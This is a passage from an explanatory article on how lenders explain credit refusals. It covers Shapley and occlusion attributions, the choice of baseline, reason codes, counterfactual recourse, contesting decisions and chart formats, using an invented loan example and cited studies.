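Here S is any group of features that excludes j, and |S| is the number of features in it. The term v(S) is the model's prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The last bracket is therefore how much j changes the prediction when the features in S already have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, and Σ means adding up the results for every possible S. With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of one half. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley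 Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, derives the same two-feature average from first principles.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a set of several conditions, including that the contributions add up to the whole gap and that a feature that never changes the prediction gets nothing. But nothing in the model determines which feature produced the joint 6 points, so splitting them equally is a convention.

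The number of predictions needed doubles with each extra feature. Two features need four predictions and 20 need about a million, which Nair and colleagues still consider practical. For models with more features, lenders use software that avoids computing every prediction. The most common method is SHAP, which has a version for any model (KernelSHAP) and a faster one for models built from decision trees (TreeSHAP). Another method, LIME, makes random variations of the applicant's record and fits a simple additive formula to the model's predictions for them.

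### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion is simpler. Analysts start with the applicant's record and reset only one feature to its baseline value. Without the missed payment, the estimate falls from 18% to 8%, so the missed payment gets 10 points. Without the high balance, it falls from 18% to 10%, so the balance gets 8.

The 10 and 8 points add up to 18, although the gap is only 12, because occlusion counts the joint 6 points twice. The total happens to equal the applicant's 18% risk, so a reader could easily mistake the 10 and the 8 for parts of that risk.

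The points assigned to individual factors can add up to much more than the total risk. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) applied occlusion to QCancer, a British model that estimates cancer risk. The fictional patient is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has indigestion, little appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Using a healthy 40-year-old woman as the comparison, occlusion assigns 30.8 points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age, 22.1 to indigestion, 17.7 to smoking and 11.3 to loss of appetite. These add up to about 111 points, more than three times her estimated risk.

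Each of these figures is still the correct answer to a narrow question. If the patient had no difficulty swallowing and nothing else changed, QCancer would put her risk at about 1.1%. Shapley values can't be subtracted in this way. Subtracting the 5 points attributed to a loan applicant's high balance from 18% gives 13%, but the model's estimate without the high balance is 10%.

Occlusion fails when either of two problems alone is enough to raise the risk. Suppose the lender's model gave 18% to anyone with a missed payment, a high balance or both. Removing one problem from a record with both would leave the risk at 18%, so each would get 0 points and the lender would have no reason to give the applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use this kind of case to argue that the effects of removing single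 features cannot determine the principal reasons.

### A different baseline, a different main reason

Shapley values also depend on the choice of comparison group. The table shows the values for the same refusal and model with four baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline risk | Missed payment | High card balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 6% | 7 | 5 |
| All applicants, averaged | 7% | 6.4 | 4.6 |
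| High card balance only | 8% | 10 | 0 |
| Earlier missed payment only | 10% | 0 | 8 |

When the applicant is compared with one who already has a missed payment, the calculation attributes all 8 points to the balance and none to the missed payment. A lender could therefore name either problem as the only reason for the refusal and support it with a correct calculation.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against the common baseline that sets every feature to zero, because zero often has no useful meaning. For example, a lender would not compare an applicant with someone aged zero.

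Analysts also choose the unit in which they measure the gap. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, because credit models usually work on that scale. For the invented loan, switching to log-odds raises the missed payment's share only from 58% to 60%. With three or more features, the switch can change their ranking.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the baseline matters in a more realistic model. They simulated credit records and compared refused applicants with two sets of people who had only just passed. One set was a random sample of these people, and the other contained those whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. Switching sets changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since replacing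 the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed the main reason for only 7%.

One simulated applicant had a recent serious payment problem and was using 53% of the available card credit. In the random sample, average card use was also 53%, but only about half the people had any late payments, so the payment problem was the main reason by a wide margin. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but their average card use was only 27%, so card use became the main reason when the applicant was compared with them. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, but both groups fit the American regulator's description of people at or slightly above the passing score. The main reason given in a refusal letter therefore depends on the choice of comparison group, which the applicant never sees.

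### From attributions to a letter

A lender then has to turn its attributions into reason codes, the standard phrases on a refusal letter. It ranks the features, groups related ones, gives the groups plain names and cuts the list to a few items, losing some information at each step.

A ranked list of reasons doesn't show how much each one contributed. In a simulated example by Nair and colleagues, a refused applicant's short credit history accounts for 59% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for 36%. A letter would list both without showing that the first mattered much more. Ranking also leaves out whatever counted in the applicant's favour, which is reasonable in a list of reasons for refusal but gives the reader a one-sided picture.

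Grouping related features keeps the same reason from appearing twice in a letter. Another applicant in the same example had three features for late payments, which ranked first, second and fourth. When Nair and colleagues merged the ten features into five groups, late payments became a single reason that accounted for 76% of the gap. Grouping also helps when a lender has split one large problem into so many small features that none would make the list on its own.

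But when a reason covers a group of features, the applicant can't tell which entry is responsible. If a lender groups card balance, credit limit and the share of the limit in use, the applicant doesn't know whether to look for a wrong balance or a wrong limit. Analysts also have to recalculate the attribution for the whole group, because the separate features' Shapley values do not generally add up to it, as Sudjianto and Burakov show.

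The name given to a reason can leave out whether a value was too high or too low. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the commentary on Regulation B, allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Readers will then guess the direction, sometimes wrongly. The simulated applicant with the serious payment problem had a credit history of more than 24 years. This long history counted against the applicant because of an interaction that the researchers had built into the simulation, and it was the second-largest reason when they used the random sample. Almost anyone in that position who received a letter citing "length of credit history" would conclude that the lender had the wrong file.

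Lenders also have an incentive to choose vague names. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study for the American non-profit FinRegLab, reports that broad or standard phrases help lenders limit legal uncertainty and protect details of how they assess borrowers. The CFPB warned against this in its 2023 circular. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the agency withdrew that circular in 2025, along with the one on complex models, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

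The last step is to limit the number of reasons, usually to four. Blattner and colleagues question how much information is left when a lender compresses 100 or even 10,000 features into four phrases. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives a rough idea for one set of credit models, in which the five most important features accounted for 67% of the total importance. Four reasons would therefore leave out at least a third, although the share for a particular applicant could be higher or lower.

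The limit on the number of reasons can also exclude the most useful one. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems. Late payments raise the log-odds of default by 3, and credit inquiries raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and high card use together raise them by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each problem 2, so a letter limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either problem on the letter. If the high card use was an error in the file, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

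### How attributions can mislead

Different methods can give different reasons for the same case. Blattner and colleagues had commercial and open-source tools pick the four features most responsible for each of 3,000 refusals. The tools that did best on the researchers' accuracy tests picked many of the same features, but their picks overlapped little with those of the tools that did badly. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across all cases, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

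Even two versions of SHAP can give different results. *XALIGN* (2026) compares three methods on a credit model. In the TreeSHAP and LIME results, age pushed the prediction one way for the youngest borrowers and the other way for several older groups. KernelSHAP gave the same result for the youngest but showed almost no effect for most of the other groups. *XALIGN* proposes putting more trust in patterns that appear in the results of several methods. This helps to catch results peculiar to one method, but agreement is weak evidence on its own, because the results of the inaccurate tools in the FinRegLab study also tended to agree with one another.

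Correlated features cause a different kind of error. Suppose the lender also records overdrafts, which its model doesn't use, and most people with high card balances are overdrawn. One version of Shapley values, called conditional, fills in the missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. An overdraft makes a high balance more likely, so this method attributes part of the balance's effect on the score to the overdraft. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* includes an example in which a feature the model never uses is given as much weight as one it does use. A lender that cited such an unused feature in a refusal letter would break the American rule that reasons must relate only to factors the lender scored.

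Analysts can avoid this by changing each feature independently of the others, as in the loan example. The model then has to make predictions for combinations that hardly exist, such as a high balance on a card with a tiny limit, and those predictions may be poor. Nair and colleagues recommend changing strongly correlated features together, which is another reason to group them before calculating anything.

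Attributions can also be unstable. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a model fixed but replaced exact ages with coarser values. The predicted class changed in at most 6% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same. Some change was expected, because SHAP was in effect explaining a slightly different record. LIME's results varied even when Patel only ran it again, by 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The overall ranking of features hardly changed, but these results suggest that a letter should not rely on the exact sizes of attributions.

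Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, likewise give LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4. Their scores are judgements based on earlier research, and they caution that approximate versions of SHAP may be less faithful than exact calculations.

SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person's. A dishonest lender can train its model to recognise such records and score them without bias while it discriminates against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and concluded that explanations calculated after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Checking whether a lender discriminates therefore requires access to the model and its decisions,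 because the reasons in its refusal letters could conceal discrimination.

A lender could keep the missed payment off its letter without tampering with the model, by choosing the baseline that already contains one. The arithmetic in each letter would be correct, so to detect the manipulation, an auditor would have to ask why the lender chose that baseline.

Finally, readers may mistake an attribution, which describes the model, for a statement about causes in the world. The 5 points attributed to the card balance do not mean that paying off the card would make this person 5 points less likely to miss a payment. A high balance may partly reflect something else, such as an unstable income, which paying off the card would not fix. Blattner and colleagues point out that lenders cannot learn such causal relationships from their data alone. A letter can say that a high balance "raised our estimate",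 but not that it "makes you more likely to miss a payment", because the calculation does not support a causal claim.

### Testing reasons and choosing a baseline

Lenders can test whether the reasons they give are faithful to the model. Blattner and colleagues did this in two ways for their 3,000 refusals. They checked whether other applicants with similar values on the four named features were also refused. They also checked whether improving those features lowered the predicted risk more than improving random or closely related features did. Tools that chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values did well on both simple and complex models. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP values by size regardless of direction, did well only on simple models. Ignoring direction is an obvious mistake in a refusal letter, because a feature that strongly helped the applicant can be listed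 as a reason for refusal.

An explanation can pass one test and fail another. Shanklin and colleagues examine two common tests. To test comprehensiveness, analysts remove the features that the explanation names, and the score should change a lot. To test sufficiency, they keep only those features, and the score should stay nearly the same. In the example of the applicant with four problems, a letter that names only card use does better on comprehensiveness, because removing card use lowers the log-odds by 4, while removing late payments lowers them by 3. A letter that names only late payments does better on sufficiency, because late payments alone add 3 to the log-odds and card use alone adds nothing.

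The better test depends on what the letter is for. If it is meant to help people find mistakes in their files, the effect of removing a feature matters more. A lender could use both Shapley values and occlusion and include any feature that ranks near the top on either. All four reasons would then fit on the letter for the applicant with four problems.

Lenders can also prevent some strange reasons by constraining the model when they build it. Nair and colleagues fitted one model without constraints and another with rules such as that more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. On new simulated cases, the constrained model ranked customers slightly better, scoring 0.797 against 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. A similar constraint on credit history would have stopped the 24-year history from counting against the applicant, but it would have made the model somewhat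 less accurate if long histories really did signal risk for similar applicants.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the baseline should be accepted applicants close to the cut-off, since the lender has to explain in the letter why it refused this person rather than accepted them. In practice, lenders often choose a baseline with much lower risk. In an example from Nair and colleagues, the cut-off is 25% and the applicant is at 29.4%, but the baseline is 1.6%. Most of the gap between the applicant and that baseline lies below the cut-off, so it has nothing to do with why the applicant narrowly missed it.

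A baseline near the cut-off can still hide a reason. The invented lender's riskiest accepted applicants have only a missed payment, so a comparison with them alone would leave the missed payment off the letter. If the lender also includes the equally numerous accepted applicants with only a high balance, the missed payment gets 5 points and the balance 4. It is therefore safer to average over a range of accepted applicants, choose that range before looking at individual cases, and check whether another reasonable range would change the main reason. If it would, the letter should not call either one "the main reason".

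The lender should also tell the applicant which comparison it used. For this refusal, one sentence would be enough: "The accepted applicants closest to our limit had either an earlier missed payment or a high card balance, but your record shows both."

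## Telling people what would change the score and how to challenge it

A refused applicant who knows the lender's reasons can improve their record and apply again, which researchers call recourse, or dispute the decision. A refusal letter that helps with one can be useless for the other. Huang and Grote explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) that recourse is cooperative, because the applicant accepts the decision and asks what to do next, while a challenge is adversarial, because the applicant suspects a mistake that the lender may prefer not to reveal.

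### Finding a nearby record that would pass

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. To produce one, a computer searches for a record that is as close as possible to the applicant's but gets a different result. For the invented lender, it looks for the altered record x′ that solves:

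Minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 15%

x is the applicant's real record, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's estimate for the altered version, and d measures the distance between the two records. The lender only has to run its model on altered records, so it can tell the applicant what would change the score without disclosing a formula.

The invented model allows only three other records:

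| Altered record | Features changed | Estimate | Can the applicant bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower card balance | 1 | 10% | Yes, by paying down the card |
| No earlier missed payment | 1 | 8% | No, unless the entry is wrong |
| Neither problem | 2 | 6% | Only in part |

All three would pass. If distance means the number of features changed, the first two are equally close, so the formula doesn't determine which one the lender should mention. With more detailed data, the lender would also have to decide how much card debt counts as the same distance as a year of credit history. Huang and Grote point out that any such measure is contentious, because what counts as similar depends on context.

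The lower balance is the obvious choice for advice, since nobody can undo a missed payment. The change also has to be feasible for the applicant. Paying off €400 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, so a lender should offer a second option if it has one. One participant interviewed by Jin and colleagues wanted to set a budget and see only improvements that fitted it. Asking for few changes also helps, as long as the lender includes every change the applicant needs to make.

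A counterfactual describes the result an applicant needs to achieve but not the steps to achieve it, and those steps can have side effects. Taking out an instalment loan to clear a card would satisfy the invented lender, but at SCHUFA a new instalment loan can lower the score by up to 66 points. A calculation that changes one feature and holds the rest fixed leaves out this effect.

Finally, the advice has to still work when the applicant reapplies. By then, another entry in their record may have changed, or the lender may have a new model. An applicant who pays down a card and is refused again has wasted money and effort. The lender could prevent this with a promise: "If you apply again within six months with a card balance of €3,000 or less, and nothing else in your record has got worse, we will approve this loan." A lender that will not make such a promise should at least warn the applicant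 that the rule may change.

### Why a list of reasons is poor advice

The Shapley values for this refusal attributed 7 points to the missed payment and 5 to the card balance. An applicant who took these values as advice would focus on the missed payment, which they cannot change, and underestimate how much lowering the balance would help. With a cut-off of 12%, they could miss out on the loan, because subtracting 5 points from 18% leaves 13%, which would wrongly suggest that lowering the balance was not enough.

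People read lists of reasons for a score as advice on what to change. Jin and colleagues showed 32 laypeople in the Vancouver area paper mock-ups of explanations, including one for a diabetes risk score. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise and decided to change their diet instead of going to the gym. Another said the list showed what mattered most, "so you could target the biggest factors". But a factor's importance in the current score doesn't show how much the person could change that factor, or whether changing it would improve their health.

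Counterfactuals suited this purpose better. A participant who wanted to raise the price of a house called the counterfactual card "the only one that really tells me that I can do something". Other participants could not tell it apart from the list of important features, because both highlighted features. A lender can reduce this confusion by putting the advice under its own heading and wording it as a condition: "If your card balance had been €3,000 or less, we would have approved the loan."

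### Single values and ranges

That sentence gives a range of acceptable balances. The lender could instead have named a single balance that would pass, such as €2,500. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in a study of 252 American adults recruited online. Participants played applicants whom an automated system had refused a loan. The system used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term.

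Some participants saw a set of values, one for each feature, that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854. The rest saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013, and an application inside every range was certain to pass. The researchers presented the values or ranges in a table, a written sentence or number lines, which made six groups.

Everyone then answered 12 questions that had correct answers. In four, they picked the change most likely to win approval, and in another four, they predicted whether a new application would be approved. In the last four, they identified which feature of an approved application could most easily cause a refusal if it changed slightly. That last skill matters to someone who has to keep their finances steady while they reapply.

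| Average result | Ranges | Single values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 12 | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Perceived understanding out of 25 | 18.33 | 13.49 |
| Predictions made with high confidence, out of 4 | 2.17 | 1.31 |

These differences are large, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. Readers with the range can look up whether $950 would pass, which they could not work out from knowing only that $854 does. The experiment therefore shows that lay readers can use the extra information, but not that ranges are clearer in themselves. In their written answers, 45 of the 125 people with single values described judging applications by how close they came to the example, which is unreliable because a nearby value can still fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. Of the 127 people with ranges, 59 described checking whether the values fell inside them.

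In the invented loan example, an applicant who owes €3,400 and reads "€2,500" might pay off €900 when €400 would be enough. Giving a range avoids this. But some methods of calculating ranges don't guarantee that every value in the range will pass, so a lender has to check this before printing one.

The layout had no detectable effect on comprehension. Perceived understanding rose with comprehension, unlike in some other studies. But perceived understanding and confidence in answers together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in comprehension scores, so a lender would learn little about how well a particular reader understood an explanation by asking whether it was clear.

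Neither version explained why the system had chosen those values, and 69 of the 252 participants expressed confusion about this in their comments, especially when the system suggested something odd, such as asking for a larger loan. That suggestion can be sensible, since a bank may lose money on very small loans. If the lender knows the reason, it should add a sentence explaining it. If nobody at the lender can explain the suggestion, the lender has good reason to examine the model before sending the letter.

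### What makes people satisfied with the advice

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) looks at what people like in a counterfactual. The analysis covers 196 of the 206 people who rated the study's 30 counterfactuals. Each person rated their overall satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility, completeness and fairness.

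The best predictors of satisfaction were whether the change seemed feasible and whether the person believed it would bring about the promised result. Domnich and colleagues call this belief "trust", but it is narrower than trust in a score or its maker. When the other ratings stayed the same, one extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. Completeness came next, at 0.17. All seven ratings together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five ratings other than the top two explained 58%.

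The same people gave all the ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on every measure, so these figures can't show that more feasible advice would make people more satisfied. The study also didn't test whether anyone understood the advice or whether it was true. In one item, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week was told that she "must" get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. A reader could find that believable, but the model only predicts who earns more, and a changed prediction doesn't show that the degree would raise her pay.

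### Changing the estimate or changing the risk

The loan advice has the same weakness. If the applicant pays down the card, the estimate will certainly fall to 10%, but the real risk may not. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes successful recourse as a change in both, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower goes on to repay it.

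Suppose that all 40 people with both problems borrow from relatives to get their card balances down, and that this does nothing for their ability to repay. They now look like the 80 applicants who have only an earlier missed payment. The real risk in the combined group is:

(80 × 10% + 40 × 18%) ÷ 120 = 12.7%

At first the lender accepts all 120 at an estimated 10% and loses more than it expected. When it updates the model with the new results, everyone in the group gets 12.7%. That is still below the 15% cut-off, but with a 12% cut-off the lender would now refuse all 120, including the 80 who did nothing and would have qualified before. Advice that changes only the estimate can therefore stop working because people follow it, and it can hurt others.

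Detailed advice also favours people with money. Huang and Grote warn that it could increase inequality, because people who are already privileged find it easier to adjust their records strategically. An applicant with well-off relatives can clear a credit card balance for a month, while someone without them may have to save for a year to do the same.

The outcome is better if high balances themselves cause missed payments, for instance because the monthly card bill leaves too little for the loan. A lender can look for evidence of this by following people who lowered their balances and then got loans. The advice may be reducing real risk if about 10 in 100 of them miss a payment, but not if the number stays near 18. Even a drop to 10 would not be proof, since people who manage to pay down a card may have been in a better position to begin with. Until it has such evidence, a lender should make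 promises only about the estimate and the decision, which it controls.

### What a person needs for a challenge

Advice on how to reapply assumes that the first decision was right. An applicant who thinks it was wrong needs different information depending on the kind of error. The examples below again use the invented lender, which counts a card balance above €3,000 as high.

| What went wrong | Example | What the applicant needs |
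|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The missed payment belongs to someone with the same name | The entries used, proof of the correct facts, and the estimate after correction |
| A wrongly applied rule | The lender treated a balance of €2,800 as high | The rule, the cut-off and the steps from the record to the result |
| A missing fact | The payment was late because the bank's own system had failed | A chance to submit evidence, and a reviewer who can act on it |
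| A bad rule | Only 9 in 100 people scored at 18% miss a payment | Results for many borrowers, or someone with access to them |

Wrong data is the easiest error for an applicant to prove. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, removing it puts the estimate at 8%, and the lender should reverse its decision. But the applicant has to notice the error first, and someone told only to lower their card balance has no reason to check for it. An explanation that the missed payment changed the score would alert them to the error, even though it is useless as advice.

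Huang and Grote give a similar example, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If the bank has the wrong figures, a counterfactual exposes the error only if it happens to mention that ratio. They suggest the simpler method of showing applicants the data on file and asking whether it is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run the model on a limited number of alternative records to see whether a correction changes the result.

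In Aisha's case, the bank might also have the right debts and income but calculate the ratio incorrectly. Someone has to repeat the calculation to find a wrongly applied rule. A consumer can do this with SCHUFA's points table, but not with a complex model. A reviewer can do it for them if the lender has kept the data, the version of the model and the cut-off it used that day.

Sometimes the data and the calculation are correct, but the model lacks a relevant fact. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual reasoning does not apply. To make this argument, he needs to know that the model relied on his diet and to have a fair amount of medical knowledge.

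Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence". They prove that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker's predictions are the best possible for the information it has. In practice, though, the lender has no model for a bank's system failure, so the applicant has to argue that it changes the risk, and the two sides have to negotiate. Applicants will also mostly submit facts in their own favour, so a reviewer should ask how often people with the same excuse repay, not just whether the story is sympathetic.

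### Showing that the rule is bad

Huang and Grote make developers and the institutions that use a model responsible for showing that it is reliable, because few applicants have the statistical training to test it. An applicant can fairly ask whether anyone independent has tested the score's calibration and what they found.

Discrimination is a partial exception. If changing only an applicant's recorded ethnicity would turn a refusal into an approval, Huang and Grote consider that enough to demand a review, even if a lower card balance would also have changed the result or the lender considers the balance the "main" reason.

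It can be hard to find the counterfactual that reveals discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone who tested each change separately would miss this. With five protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to test. If the model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, changing the recorded ethnicity will reveal nothing, and ethnicity may not be recorded at all.

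Lenders can also check whether the result depends on arbitrary choices made while building the model, such as the random numbers used to start training. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend building many models by the same process and reporting how often their decisions about the applicant differ. If 70 of 100 equally good models reject the applicant and 30 accept, at least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is right.

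The 30% figure shows that the decision was close enough to depend partly on chance, which is a good argument for a human review but not for automatic approval. It does not mean this refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the lender's model is one of the 70 that were correct.

### When an explanation looks wrong

An applicant might also try to use the explanation itself as evidence. If it suggests that asking for more money would improve the chance of approval, it seems natural to conclude that the model is broken and the refusal should be overturned.

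Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this conclusion does not follow. Suppose the lender accepts an applicant who owes €3,000 and refuses an otherwise identical one who owes €3,001. If the two should get the same decision, the comparison shows that the lender made a mistake, but the mistake may be the acceptance rather than the refusal.

They prove versions of this for three common methods: counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a few conditions that nearly always produce the same result in similar cases. In each proof they assume that the person's intuition is correct, and often it isn't. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, for example, because only one of them is legally an adult. Most models also make some errors, so finding one in a similar case reveals little about a particular decision. The proofs do not cover Shapley values,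 which the paper dismisses briefly in a footnote.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) raises a different objection, that anyone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This applies less to counterfactuals, because the 10% for a lower balance is the model's own output and a reviewer can confirm it by running the model again.

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, which partly answers the German proofs. A strange counterfactual may justify a review even if it doesn't justify overturning the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave aside discrimination, where a single counterfactual is most persuasive. So the proofs give a lender good grounds to refuse an automatic reversal, but not to ignore the complaint.

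To make counterfactuals more useful in a dispute, Huang and Grote would let applicants ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. This would stop lenders from choosing only the counterfactuals that suit them. But it would cost money, and people could use the answers to reconstruct a model or infer private information, so the number of questions would need a limit. Four questions would be enough to work out the invented lender's whole model, though a real model would take far more.

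*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes an easier response, which is to attach a plain-language card to each explanation stating what readers can and cannot conclude from it. One of its two examples is a card for counterfactuals in loan decisions. A warning would be useful there, because a small change in an applicant's record can produce quite different advice. A card can only stop readers from assuming they have evidence they lack, and cannot supply that evidence.

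Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to see their data, test alternatives, learn how far equally good models disagree and submit new facts. The right to express a view fairly directly supports submitting new facts, but the case for the other three is more speculative. Even the counterfactuals the Court of Justice suggested fall well short of letting people question the model.

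### Explanation or justification

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) objects to the whole approach because developers designed most explanation methods to help them improve models. A consumer who receives the results therefore gets technical details instead of arguments. Górski calls this "regulatory fiction", meaning that the company complies on paper and the consumer gains nothing they can use.

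Górski's argument rests on a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, but doesn't have to describe what happened in their brain during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert also has to do more than cite the expert's opinion. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a score should likewise explain which data it used, why those data are relevant and how they led to the decision under the law and its own lending terms.

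Górski is right that "missed payment 7, card balance 5" gives an applicant little to challenge. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) had already questioned whether explanations for end users could serve as legal reasons, and warned that companies could use them to manipulate people. But Górski's evidence about users comes mostly from lawyers who found technical explanations unfamiliar, and Górski does not test whether refused borrowers understand a justification any better than a technical explanation.

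A bank can also write a persuasive justification for a refusal that its model made for some other reason, a risk that technical explanations were meant to reduce. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by logical rules because the models sometimes invent facts. That would make convincing justifications easier to produce, so checking them against the scoring model would matter even more. Sovrano and colleagues take a narrower approach. They identify the properties that the EU's AI Act requires of an explanation, such as faithfulness, and rank technical methods by how well they provide them.

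Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the academic literature that tries to connect the legal and technical sides of explanation, and SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) summarises their finding as mostly failure. The finding concerns the research, not the letters that lenders send, but a lender should not assume that an explanation is legally adequate just because a published method produced it.

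The two approaches are compatible if the lender bases its justification on what the model did. For the invented loan, it could write: "We lend when we expect no more than 15 in 100 similar borrowers to miss a payment within a year, because above that level our losses exceed what we earn. Your file shows an earlier missed payment and a card balance of €3,400. Among past borrowers with both, 18 in 100 missed a payment. If either entry is wrong, or there is something we should know about it, please tell us and a member of staff will review the decision."

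The applicant or a regulator can check each sentence. The applicant can dispute or explain the two entries. A regulator can ask for the records behind the 18 and the accounts behind the 15, which the applicant could never obtain alone.

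## Choosing between text, charts and interactive explanations

After a lender decides which reasons to give a refused applicant, it has to present them in a form the applicant can read. Researchers have tested sentences, charts, combinations of the two, tools that let people try other values, and text written by language models. Their results conflict in places, partly because several experiments changed both the reasons and the format.

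### One refusal in four formats

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with the accepted applicants closest to its limit, as recommended earlier. The average estimate for those accepted applicants is 9%, and the Shapley values are 5 points for the missed payment and 4 points for the balance.

As text, this becomes: "Our estimate for your application is 18%. The average for the accepted applicants closest to our limit is 9%. Your earlier missed payment accounts for 5 points of the difference and your high card balance for the other 4."

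As a ranked list:

1. Earlier missed payment
2. High card balance

As a bar chart, with one block for each percentage point:

```
Earlier missed payment  █████  +5 points
High card balance       ████   +4 points
```

As a waterfall chart, in which each reason starts where the last one ended:

```
Accepted applicants near our limit  █████████           9%
Earlier missed payment                       █████      +5 points
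High card balance                                 ████  +4 points
Your estimate                       ██████████████████  18%
```

The text is the easiest to start with, because the reader only needs to know that a "point" is a percentage point. It gets harder to follow as the lender adds reasons, since few people can compare ten numbers spread over a paragraph. To read the list, the applicant has to know that the reasons are ordered by size, and even then can't tell that the first is only slightly bigger than the second.

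The bar chart makes the sizes easy to compare. But it doesn't show the 9% or the 18%, so it needs a caption explaining what the points add up to. If some features lowered the estimate, the reader also has to know which side of the chart means more risk.

The waterfall chart includes both percentages, but the reader has to know that only the length of the middle bars matters, not their position. This is a particular problem if the lender draws its 15% limit on the chart. The missed payment takes the total to 14%, and the card balance then takes it over the limit, so the balance looks like the reason for the refusal. If the lender puts the balance first, the total reaches 13% and the missed payment then takes it over the limit, so the missed payment looks like the reason. The 14% also isn't the estimate for any real applicant, since someone with only a missed payment is at 10%.

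### How people read charts of reasons

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra information in a waterfall chart helps. It also tested the force plot, another standard SHAP chart, which puts all the reasons on one horizontal strip, with those that raise the prediction on one side and those that lower it on the other. The study had 546 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each in one of two online experiments. Each person saw two of the three types of chart, explaining a model's price predictions for two houses in Boston, and answered nine questions about each. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether they raised or lowered the price, and the combined effect of several features.

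People did equally well with bar charts and waterfall charts, even on questions about combined effects, which the waterfall chart should have made easier. They did worse with the force plot in the first experiment, mainly when it was the first chart they saw. For the second experiment, the researchers redesigned the waterfall chart to read from top to bottom and moved the price-raising features in the force plot to the right, but neither change clearly helped.

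Under the statistical model that Collaris and colleagues fitted to the first experiment, a typical participant would get about 87% of the basic questions right with a bar chart and 77% with a force plot. Accuracy with a bar chart would fall to about 44% on questions about the direction of an effect and 49% on questions about combined effects. A broader public would probably do worse. Participants who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

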